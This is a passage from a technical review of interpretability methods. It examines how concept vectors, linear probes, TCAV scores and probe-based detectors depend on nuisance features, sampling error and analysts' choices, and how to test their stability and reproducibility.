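- surgeon or nurse in short biographies, with gender as the nuisance
- negative opinion in Amazon reviews, with negation words such as "not" and "never" as the nuisance
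- negative opinion in Amazon reviews, with first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the nuisance

People wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models then judged each edit without being told which text was the original. Klein kept only the edits that both models passed, which left 41% for the restaurant reviews, 93% for the biographies, and 58% and 68% for the two Amazon settings.

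For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, using ten methods at each of seven layers. The methods were the difference of means, logistic regression with five penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the label. Klein fitted each probe on 2,000 training texts and repeated the fit on three samples. The main results are for ρ = 0.9, which is close to the natural rate in the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

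The next table covers only probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lies within 0.01 of zero.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
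| Negative opinion, negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion, first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 54% to 83% of the way to the other class, depending on which of the equally accurate probes was used. In the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent in accuracy, but gender influenced some of those 65 more than four times as much as others. An auditor who chooses among these probes by accuracy therefore leaves gender's influence on the score more or less to chance.

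Small differences in accuracy don't reliably show which probes are less sensitive to nuisance features. Across settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Checking that the score responds to the target isn't enough either. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, the near-best probes' scores moved by 84% to 119% of the class gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

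The two Amazon settings help explain where the sensitivity comes from. Negation is naturally about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones (64% against 30%), whereas first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet when Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation with the target in training, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A team therefore has to check for anything correlated with the concept in its own examples, including nuisances that seem unrelated to it.

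A further test shows how this could affect an audit. Klein trained toxicity probes on comments in which toxicity usually went together with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. More often than not, the most accurate probes ranked harmless comments that mentioned these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. The judges rejected most of the edits in this test, so the edits are weak evidence, but the ranking does not depend on them.

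### Reducing the mixture and what it costs

Balancing the training examples removes most of the net effect. At ρ = 0.5, the sensitivity of the near-best probes was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, it was still between 0.02 and 0.28, and the median absolute change in individual review scores was 0.25, compared with a median net change of 0.07. The directions for service and food overlap in both models, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, so some mixing is to be expected even with balanced data.

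Balanced training may look worse than it is. The best AUROC for service in Qwen was 0.924 with balanced data and 0.966 with correlated data, but each figure comes from test data with the same correlation as the training data. When good food usually accompanies good service, including food in the score makes it better at predicting service. A team that compared the two figures directly would therefore prefer the score that mixes food with service.

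Some combinations, such as male nurses, may be too rare to balance. As an alternative, Klein labels the nuisance in a development set and chooses the probe with the highest AUROC on only the conflicting texts, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This worked better when the candidates included probes with the nuisance erased. To make these, Klein compares texts with and without the nuisance within each target class, then removes the directions along which their activations differ before fitting the classifier. The table shows the average sensitivity in Qwen, with the change in overall AUROC in parentheses.

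| Target and nuisance | Chosen by overall AUROC | Chosen on conflicting texts | Chosen on conflicting texts, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Negative opinion, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Negative opinion, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |

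The rule reduces accuracy so little that an audit team with nuisance labels has little reason not to use it. For the toxicity probes the reduction was larger, up to 0.036 on average when erased probes were available. The rule also needs a minimum overall accuracy. In conflicting texts, the concept is present exactly when the nuisance is absent, so the score −N would have a perfect AUROC there even though it ignores the concept.

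Klein notes that the two judges agreed only poorly to moderately and that human labels were available only for the restaurant reviews. Filtering the edits also mattered most for the restaurant reviews, where the sensitivity of near-best Qwen probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on accepted edits but from 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits. The exact values are therefore uncertain, though equally accurate probes differed in sensitivity under every filter Klein tried. The study covers only linear probes in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

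### How the choice of examples changes the meaning

A team can also change what a vector measures by taking its examples from a different collection. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) showed this for a scene-recognition network. The researchers fitted vectors for 32 concepts twice, once on images from ADE20k and once on images from Pascal, both part of Broden. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

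Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is that the collections contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Sampling error may also contribute, since 0.5% of the ADE20k training images is only about 60. Separating the two causes would require measuring the split-half agreement within each collection. If that agreement were only 0.1 in both, we would expect a cosine of about 0.1 between the collections even if the underlying directions were identical. If it were 0.8 in both, the collections would be defining different concepts.

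One recommendation is to use examples that resemble the network's training data. This makes the vector more relevant to the network's normal behaviour, but it also preserves the correlations in that data, which an auditor may want to remove.

Nicolson and colleagues study such correlations, which they call entanglement. They define a vector for one concept as entangled with another concept if it gives every example of that other concept a higher score than every example that lacks it. They trained networks on three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same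 concept's vector.

Even the slight association affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in the balanced version, but "red" also scored high when only triangles could be red. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and was therefore unlikely to be using colour. But a network could treat red as extra evidence without making any mistakes, because every red striped object in this version is a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares would show whether it uses colour.

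The reference examples, or negatives, matter as much as the concept examples. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues first contrasted 70 images of each medical concept with random skin images, and the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. They then used images that dermatology experts had labelled as lacking the feature, which raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. The vectors trained with random negatives did not show this pattern. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores of either set of vectors.

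They attribute the similarity to the shared negatives, which could make the vectors similar in two ways. First, images with regular vascular structures differ from images without any by p + r, and images with irregular ones differ by p − r, where p is the effect of having vascular structures and r is the effect of regularity. If p is perpendicular to r and twice as long, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6, and both mostly measure whether vascular structures are present. Second, sampling error in the shared negatives makes the vectors more similar because both contain the same error. With a noise ratio of 20, 70 images per concept and the same 70 negatives, even two perpendicular concepts would have an expected cosine of about 0.18.

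An auditor can tell these explanations apart by using a separate set of negative examples for each vector, which removes only the similarity due to sampling error. To measure regularity, the auditor should contrast regular structures directly with irregular ones. The part p then cancels, leaving a difference of 2r.

### Detecting a concept and changing the output

A vector may pass these checks and measure the named concept well even though the model does not use that direction. A common test of whether the model uses it is to steer the model with the vector and watch the output.

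In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering it. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each concept, they computed 14 directions by increasing the penalty λ in the ridge formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which moves the direction from a classifier-like discriminant toward the difference of means. Stronger steering changes more than the target concept, so they compared the directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences.

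Detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. Across ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

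For truthfulness, the direction close to the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Geometry explains much of this gap, because directions at the probe end of the range had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. Most of that gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. The overall ranking of the directions held, but the exact best direction is not a stable property of the concept.

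If steering with classifier weights has little effect, the model may still use the concept, since steering with the difference of means might have moved the output several times as far. A strong effect isn't conclusive either, because the push may produce activations that never occur in normal use, and some of the effect may not be specific to the concept. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed models towards "unknown" on factual questions, the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions they had previously got wrong with low consistency. Pushing them in a random direction with the same side effect also raised this share by 1 to 9 points.

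### Why removing one direction settles little

Ablation approaches the problem from the other side. The analyst removes the component of the activation h along a unit vector w,

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

and measures how much worse the model performs. Researchers often read a large drop as evidence that the model needs the concept and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows, because the concept usually remains in the activations.

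Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no concept y twice, as the activation (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. If later layers read the first entry, the model's performance collapses even though y is still available. If they read the second, performance doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on y.

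Jiang tested this on five types of small network with 128 dimensions, trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang removed one direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 networks. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced one transformer's task accuracy by almost a third, yet the new probe scored 1.000. On the other two tasks, removing it reduced task accuracy by at most 4.9%. By the usual interpretation, this would mean the networks hardly needed the information.

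Jiang then used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove that direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, or until a fixed limit.
4. Remove all these directions from the running model and compare the damage with that from an equally large random subspace.

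The near-zero results reversed. In nine of the ten combinations of network type and task for strings and permutations, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with at most 3.9% when random subspaces were removed. For brackets, the method reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and removing that many random directions also did serious damage. When only 32 directions were removed, the transformer lost 83%, versus 4% for a random subspace.

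These results show convincingly that the single-direction test had failed, but they tell us less about what an audit would find. In the string and permutation tasks, the probed variable is the network's answer, and most of the tests were at the last layer. The output stage there is itself close to a linear probe, so we would expect it to fail once no linear probe works. One network was an exception, since it still solved the task after 23 removals had left a new probe at chance. An auditor usually asks about a concept such as gender, which is not the model's output and may influence it only slightly.

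The same problem occurs in language models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing one truth direction left the information fully readable from the remaining dimensions. Removing two, four or eight directions reduced its decodability to about 0.6 at layer 32 but left it at 0.91 or more at layer 24. The paper rightly draws no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ablating probe directions in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes had small effects, similar to those of ablating random directions. By Jiang's argument, this result shows that the networks can do without the information only if a new probe fails to recover it after the ablation.

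If the drop far exceeds the drop from random directions with similar variance, later layers must be sensitive to the direction, but they may be using a nuisance that the vector also contains. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a model's activations into separate features and removed different groups of them. Removing features selected only for their alignment with a truth probe shifted the probe's reading most, by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for features also linked to the model's behaviour. Alignment with the probe did not predict the effect on the model's answers. Removing the features linked to both the probe and behaviour changed about 8% of the answers on 840 statements, nearly always from "true" to "false", so it biased the model towards "false" instead of making it more accurate.

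Removing a whole subspace makes the nuisance problem worse, because each additional direction may contain other attributes. Jiang also notes that a concept can survive in a nonlinear form that no linear probe detects. In an audit of whether a hiring model uses gender, the team should therefore fit new probes after the removal, for gender and for correlated attributes such as occupation. If the probes can still detect gender, unchanged decisions don't show that the model ignores it. If they can no longer detect occupation, changed decisions can't be attributed to gender. The team can also edit only the applicant's gender in the text and see whether the decision changes. This directly tests whether the model uses gender, wherever the model represents it, but not whether it uses the direction the team found.

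## Turning a concept vector into a score or a verdict

An audit usually reports a result computed from a concept vector, either a number, such as a TCAV score of 0.7 for "female" among rejected job applications, or a verdict, such as "this prompt is deceptive". Both depend on whether some quantity falls above or below a cut-off, so a slight change in the vector can change the result.

### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

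Let a be the activation of an input and g the function that the rest of the network computes from it. For a classifier, g is usually the logit of one class, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The concept sensitivity along a unit vector v is

S = lim (ε → 0) [g(a + εv) − g(a)] / ε = ∇g(a) · v

The gradient ∇g(a) lists how fast the output rises with each entry of the activation. If the gradient is (2, 3, 1) and v is (0.89, 0, −0.45), then the sensitivity S is 2 × 0.89 + 3 × 0 − 1 × 0.45 = 1.33. Because S is positive, a small push along v raises the output. Another input may have a different gradient and a negative sensitivity.

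The TCAV score combines these values for a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose five zebra pictures have sensitivities to "striped" of 1.3, 0.6, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.4. Three of the five are positive, so the score is 0.6. If another sample of reference images gives a vector that lowers every sensitivity by 0.2, the third becomes negative and the score falls to 0.4.

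Kim and colleagues noted that the score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, and that a different measure could include their magnitudes. Ignoring magnitudes makes scores easy to compare between classes, but also ambiguous. A score of 0.5 can mean that the concept strongly raises the output for half of the inputs and strongly lowers it for the rest, or that it hardly affects the output for any of them. If every sensitivity is exactly zero, the score is 0, the same as for a concept that always lowers the output.

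The gradient also measures only the effect of a very small change in the activation. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) instead move the activation a fixed distance along the vector and record how much the class probability changes. They tested both measures on microscope images of lymph nodes, using a network trained on data in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast. To find each image's true sensitivity, they changed its contrast by 3% and ran the network again. The fixed step ranked 92% of image pairs correctly by sensitivity to contrast, while the gradient ranked 45% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. On clothing images with artificial textures, the figures were 64% and 53%. These results don't invalidate class scores, because Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes. But an auditor shouldn't use the sign of S to explain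 a decision about one applicant.

### Why the score can stay unstable

For a fixed input, the sensitivity S is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so Wenkmann and Garreau find that its variance falls as 1/N, as the vector's does. But the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. For these inputs, even a small remaining error in the vector decides the sign of S.

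Suppose a class has 100 inputs, of which 60 have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 20 have a true sensitivity of zero. Suppose also that the 20 borderline inputs have similar gradients, so an error in the vector makes them all positive or all negative, with equal probability. The score is then either 0.8 or 0.6, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, however many reference examples the team uses. If the 20 signs changed independently, the standard deviation would be only 0.022, so most of the instability comes from using the same vector for every input.

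Wenkmann and Garreau offer this explanation as an intuition, without proof, and their fitted curves suggest that it is incomplete. As with the vectors, they fitted the score's variance with a curve of the form a/N + b. The square root of b is the standard deviation that would remain with unlimited reference examples, if the curve continued to hold.

| Layer | Remaining standard deviation, logistic regression | Remaining standard deviation, difference of means |
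|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second block | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50, third block | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | 0.150 | below 0.001 |

Borderline inputs should cause trouble for any fitting method, yet the difference of means has a much lower floor in every row. Its vectors also followed the 1/N law more closely, so part of the instability under logistic regression may come from vectors that have not settled. (The two methods have different limiting vectors and may therefore have different borderline inputs, so the comparison isn't conclusive.)

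A permanent floor also requires sensitivities of exactly zero. Schnoor and colleagues model the measured sensitivity of an input as normally distributed around its true value μ, with variance σ²/N, where N counts all the examples behind the vector. The chance of a positive sign is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For any μ other than zero, this chance approaches 0 or 1 as N grows. But if μ is a hundredth of σ, the sign is still wrong 2% of the time with 40,000 examples. Wenkmann and Garreau tested up to 300, where a very slow decline looks the same as a plateau. For a team with a realistic budget, the difference hardly matters.

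### Several small runs or one large one

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available reference examples among several runs of modest size, computing a TCAV score in each and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In the example, averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.1/√25, or 0.02. When they divided 2,000 reference images among more runs, the variance of the average fell. But all runs use the same concept examples, so averaging can't remove the error those examples cause.

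Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the data makes each vector noisier. They use all the examples to fit one vector and replace the yes-or-no vote of each input with a smooth one. In their method, α-TCAV, an input contributes

Φ(αS), with α = κ/τ

where τ is the standard error of that input's sensitivity and κ sets how decisive the votes are. For the difference of means, τ² is ∇gᵀ(Σ_c/n + Σ_r/N)∇g, where Σ_c and Σ_r are the covariance matrices of the n concept and N reference activations. The class score is the average vote. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a κ near zero gives 0.5 for every input.

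They propose two values of κ. With κ = 1, which they call α†, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured value and no prior opinion about it. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), which they call α*, the expected score equals that of an average over s runs, even though they fit only one vector. The table shows the votes for single inputs, with α* set to match five runs.

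| S/τ | TCAV | α† | α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

A change from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the TCAV vote but barely affects the smooth ones.

In the example with 20 borderline inputs, α† reduces the standard deviation of the class score from 0.1 to 0.058, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it further. For an exactly neutral input, S/τ has the same spread at every sample size, so the vote is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With α* set to match 25 runs, the standard deviation is 0.016, compared with 0.02 for averaging 25 runs. These figures assume that the other 80 inputs are far enough from zero that their votes don't change.

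The improvement from 0.02 to 0.016 cuts the variance by about a third. Under their normal model, Schnoor and colleagues prove that α* never has a higher variance than the multi-run average. The α* score is the expected value of the multi-run average given the pooled vector, so it removes the variation caused by how the data happened to be split between runs. The proof applies directly to the difference of means, where the pooled vector is the average of the runs' vectors. It also assumes that the covariance is known, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds if a team has to estimate it.

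Low variance alone doesn't make a score good, though. Raising s to 100 in the formula for α* would cut the standard deviation in the example to 0.008 without any new data, but it would do so by moving the score towards 0.5 for every concept. Even an input with a sensitivity three standard errors above zero would then contribute only 0.62.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, using a ResNet-18 with a newly trained final stage. They examined ten attributes and ten species with three random seeds. They fitted difference-of-means vectors to 40, 160 or 400 examples and redrew the examples 250 times for each setting. The multi-run method used five runs. Ordinary TCAV had the highest variance and α* the lowest. α* also closely matched the average multi-run score. For all four methods, the variance of the class score fell more slowly than 1/N as the sample size grew,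 but with difference-of-means vectors it did not level off in the range they tested.

They also measured how well the votes predicted the sign of the sensitivity along a reference vector built from separate data. α† predicted best when the reference vector pooled all examples. It was less accurate than α* when the reference vector gave each species equal weight, which removes some of the confounding between an attribute and the species that have it. This comparison covers only inputs whose reference sensitivity was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero, so it leaves out the inputs closest to neutral, for which smoothing should matter most. The reference sign also comes from another concept vector and doesn't show what the network uses.

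Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so a team that only wants to know which concepts matter most can use either remedy. A team that uses the difference of means and intends to publish a score has good reason to prefer one large run, because the same fit also gives the most stable vector and a standard error for each input.

### Stable scores that disagree

Averaging over runs makes a score repeatable only for teams that use the same run size. Suppose every input in a class has a true sensitivity of 0.1σ, where σ is the noise from a single example. The expected score with n examples per run is then Φ(0.1√n). The next table shows the effect of dividing 10,000 examples into runs of different sizes, assuming all inputs change sign together.

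| Examples per run | Number of runs | Expected score | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

An auditor who uses runs of 25 examples would report a moderate influence, and one who uses runs of 400 would report an almost universal one. Each could repeat the analysis with new examples and get nearly the same number. Their results differ because a multi-run score measures how often a vector computed from n examples gives a positive sign, and that frequency depends on n.

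For a single input, the auditors could see that they agree by converting each score and its sample size into a ratio of sensitivity to noise. The ratio is about 0.1 for both, since Φ⁻¹(0.69)/√25 ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.98)/√400 ≈ 0.1. This conversion doesn't work for a whole class's score when the ratio varies from input to input, because many different mixtures of ratios give the same average score.

Smoothing doesn't remove the dependence on sample size. In this example, the expected α† score is 0.64 with 25 examples and 0.92 with 400. A probability should become more decisive with more data, but this means that two such scores are comparable only if their sample sizes are similar. The average sensitivity, given with its standard error, avoids this problem. Its expected value is the same for every sample size when it is measured along a difference of means that the analyst has not scaled to length 1. However,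 a few inputs with large gradients can dominate the average, and its units depend on the layer.

### What the t-test over runs covers

Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to guard against meaningless vectors. They typically fit 500 vectors with different reference examples and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with those of vectors that separate one random set from another. They require a p-value below 0.01.

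The test shows whether redrawing the reference examples could explain the difference between the mean score and the neutral value. It doesn't measure how large or important that difference is. If the mean score is 0.52 and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is 1.1 with 30 runs and 4.5 with 500. Only the second result is statistically significant, although the concept's influence is the same in both cases.

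The more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept examples. Suppose an auditor picks 50 random images as the "concept", contrasts them with 50 new random images in each of 500 runs, and all inputs in the class have the same gradient. The concept images contribute the same error to every run, and each new reference set adds an error of the same typical size. If the shared error makes the sensitivity positive, most runs will give a positive sign. The share of positive runs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the t-test at the 5% level rejects whenever that share is more than about 0.04 away from 0.5. This meaningless concept would therefore pass as significant about nine times in ten. Comparing the scores with those of random vectors doesn't help, since their average is also close to 0.5.

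Pfau and colleagues found a similar failure in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They chose two combinations that seemed unrelated, colour for the class "apron" and texture for "great white shark", and the t-test reported a significant influence in 100% of the tests. They explain that it underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. (They chose the combinations by intuition, so some of these influences could be real.)

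Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which compares the real vector's score with the scores of 500 vectors fitted to shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. The false positive rate was 5% for colour and 13% for texture, and 0% for both after a correction for the number of tests. They also replaced the gradient with a fixed step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new test, but the calculation with random images shows why the t-test needed replacing.

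A test with a low false positive rate can still miss real effects. If all inputs in a class have the same gradient, as in the last block of ResNet-50, real and shuffled vectors all score exactly 0 or 1. Every shuffled score is then as far from 0.5 as the real one, and the p-value is always 1. The team would have to test an earlier layer or use a measure that includes magnitudes.

Neither test accounts for the choice of layer or fitting method, or for a nuisance attribute mixed into the concept examples. Both also treat the class inputs as fixed, although a different sample of inputs could change the score even if the vector stayed the same. For a score of 0.7 from 100 independently chosen inputs, the standard error from this sampling is about 0.05.

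### Probes used as detectors

Monitoring systems often use the probe directly instead of measuring sensitivity. They compute the score v·a for each input and flag inputs that score above a threshold. As with TCAV, the verdict is reliable only when the score is far from the threshold.

In the report's first worked example of a concept vector, the input (4, 7, 1) scored 3.13, just above the halfway point of 2.91. If sampling error changed the vector's second entry from 0 to −0.05, the cosine between the old and new vectors would be 0.999. The halfway point would fall to 2.81, but the input's score would fall to 2.78, which is below it. The score is unusually sensitive to this error because the input's second entry, 7, is far from the class averages of 2.

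We can estimate how many verdicts would change by assuming that activations of ordinary inputs are normally distributed and vary equally in all directions. Under these assumptions, the correlation between the scores from two vectors equals the cosine similarity between the vectors. The next table compares two probes, each with its threshold set to flag the same share of inputs.

| Cosine between the vectors | Inputs with different verdicts when each probe flags half | Overlap between flagged inputs when each probe flags 1% |
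|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 85% |

If two probes' vectors have a cosine of 0.95, which would pass most stability checks, one probe would not flag a third of the inputs that the other flags at the 1% level. These are all ordinary inputs, so the table describes false alarms. Inputs that show the concept strongly score far above the threshold, and both probes will usually flag them. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, so the probes will agree more than the table shows if their vectors differ mainly along directions with little variation, and less if they differ along directions with a lot. A team can measure agreement directly by refitting the probe on fresh samples and counting how many verdicts change.

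AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it averages over all possible thresholds. Two probes with the same AUROC can flag different people. The threshold also has its own sampling error. A team that sets it to flag the top 1% of 1,000 ordinary inputs relies on only ten of them, and the true false-alarm rate will typically differ from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. Heidari and colleagues found that a threshold taken from another kind of data can fail completely.

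The team can adapt the standardisation that Schnoor and colleagues use for sensitivities to probe scores. It refits the probe and its threshold on many resampled datasets, and for each input it divides the margin (score minus threshold) by the standard deviation of that margin across the refits. In the example, the margin was 0.22. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the ratio is 1.1, and Φ(1.1) gives a probability of about 0.86 that the input would stay above the threshold with unlimited data. This is not the probability that the input shows the concept, but the team can use it to identify verdicts that depend on the sample. It can send inputs with a ratio between −2 and 2 to a human reviewer instead of reporting a verdict.

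## Repeating the measurement with new data, new models and a second team

Refitting a probe on resampled data shows which verdicts depend on the sample. But every refit uses the same pool of texts, the same model and the same analysts' choices. Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability, which is agreement when one team repeats a measurement under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement when another team repeats it with its own materials. Several kinds of repetition fall between the two, and each tests only the effect of the conditions it changes.

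| What changes | What a disagreement can reveal | What the runs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the fit | A fitting method with many equally good solutions | All the examples |
| Examples, redrawn from one pool | Too small a sample | The pool's topics, writers and wording |
| Topics | A vector that partly represents subject matter | Writers and instructions |
| Writers or sources | A vector that depends on style or translation | The model and the analysis |
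| The model, retrained or updated | A finding specific to one training run or version | The analysts' materials and choices |
| The team and its materials | Choices the first team never wrote down | The name of the concept, and often the model |

The order from weak to strong is only rough. For example, retraining the model is a strong test of a claim about the model, but it doesn't test the examples.

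### Repeats with the same materials

A new random seed can't change a difference of means, but it can change the directions that analysts find without labels using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained one such autoencoder five times on a 7-billion-parameter model and paired up the directions from different runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.7. That dictionary held only 15 directions, and the paper cites a rate of about 30% for large dictionaries. An auditor who labels one direction in a large dictionary "deception" therefore can't assume that a second run would produce it.

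Redrawing the examples is a stronger test. *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two sets of examples for Gemma-2-2B, and the resulting steering vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. The circuits behind the vectors, meaning the connected features the method picks out, were less stable. Of the connections that appeared in either circuit, 77% appeared in both for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. Both draws came from the same fixed pools and may have shared examples, so the figures are weak evidence of how well vectors from new material would agree.

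### New topics: sentiment in three languages

Said and colleagues tested new topics directly, using three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama V1. In each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, they had 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages covering 25 topics, with four pairs on each topic. They used ten topics to choose the layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. They chose the layer with the highest agreement on the ten topics, among layers where the absolute cosine between the sentiment vector and a sentence-length direction was below 0.15. They also trained logistic probes on the ten topics and tested them on the fifteen.

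The next table gives the ranges over the four models for natively written texts read at the final token.

| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy at the same layer | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 0.967–1.000 | 1.14 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 0.767–0.867 | 1.78–2.03 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 0.625–0.742 | 2.57–2.95 |

The probes beat chance even where the vectors hardly agreed. Said and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, language and readout position, and 23 had a layer that passed the length check. In all 23, the 95% interval for accuracy at that layer lay above 0.5. Two vectors can each overlap with sentiment enough to predict it and still have little else in common.

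The languages kept their order when the researchers redivided the topics. Of 80 divisions (twenty per model), 77 gave a result for all three languages, and English came first and Yoruba last in every one. These divisions reuse the same messages, so they don't count as 77 replications. The results also show that low agreement makes the choice of layer unstable. In the smallest Gemma model, eighteen usable divisions of the Yoruba topics led to the choice of twelve different layers, while twenty English divisions led to five.

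Agreement falls as the number of tokens per word rises, but three languages are too few to establish why, and Said and colleagues don't claim a cause. Yoruba probably also makes up less of the models' training text than English does, which could also affect agreement.

They then compared fitting methods on the same halves. The difference of means agreed better between halves than the weights of logistic probes did in all 23 usable combinations, and in 17 of them the interval for the gap excluded zero. For English in the smallest Gemma model, agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe weights, at a layer where a probe trained on other topics classified 98% of the messages correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the researchers had chosen the layers where that method agreed best and used a single penalty for the probes.

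The length check was essential. When Said and colleagues averaged over tokens in AfroLlama, the Yoruba vector at layer 2 had an agreement of 0.943, far above any other Yoruba result. But its cosine with the length direction was 0.997, so it measured almost only message length. They built the length direction by contrasting pairs above and below the median word count, ignoring sentiment. No layer met the 0.15 limit in that case, and they reported no result. Testing on new topics can't expose this error if annoyed messages differ in length from pleased ones on every topic.

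### How many topics a stable vector needs

The general Spearman–Brown formula predicts that k times as much material raises an agreement of r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Setting the result to 0.9 and solving for k gives

k = 9(1 − r)/r.

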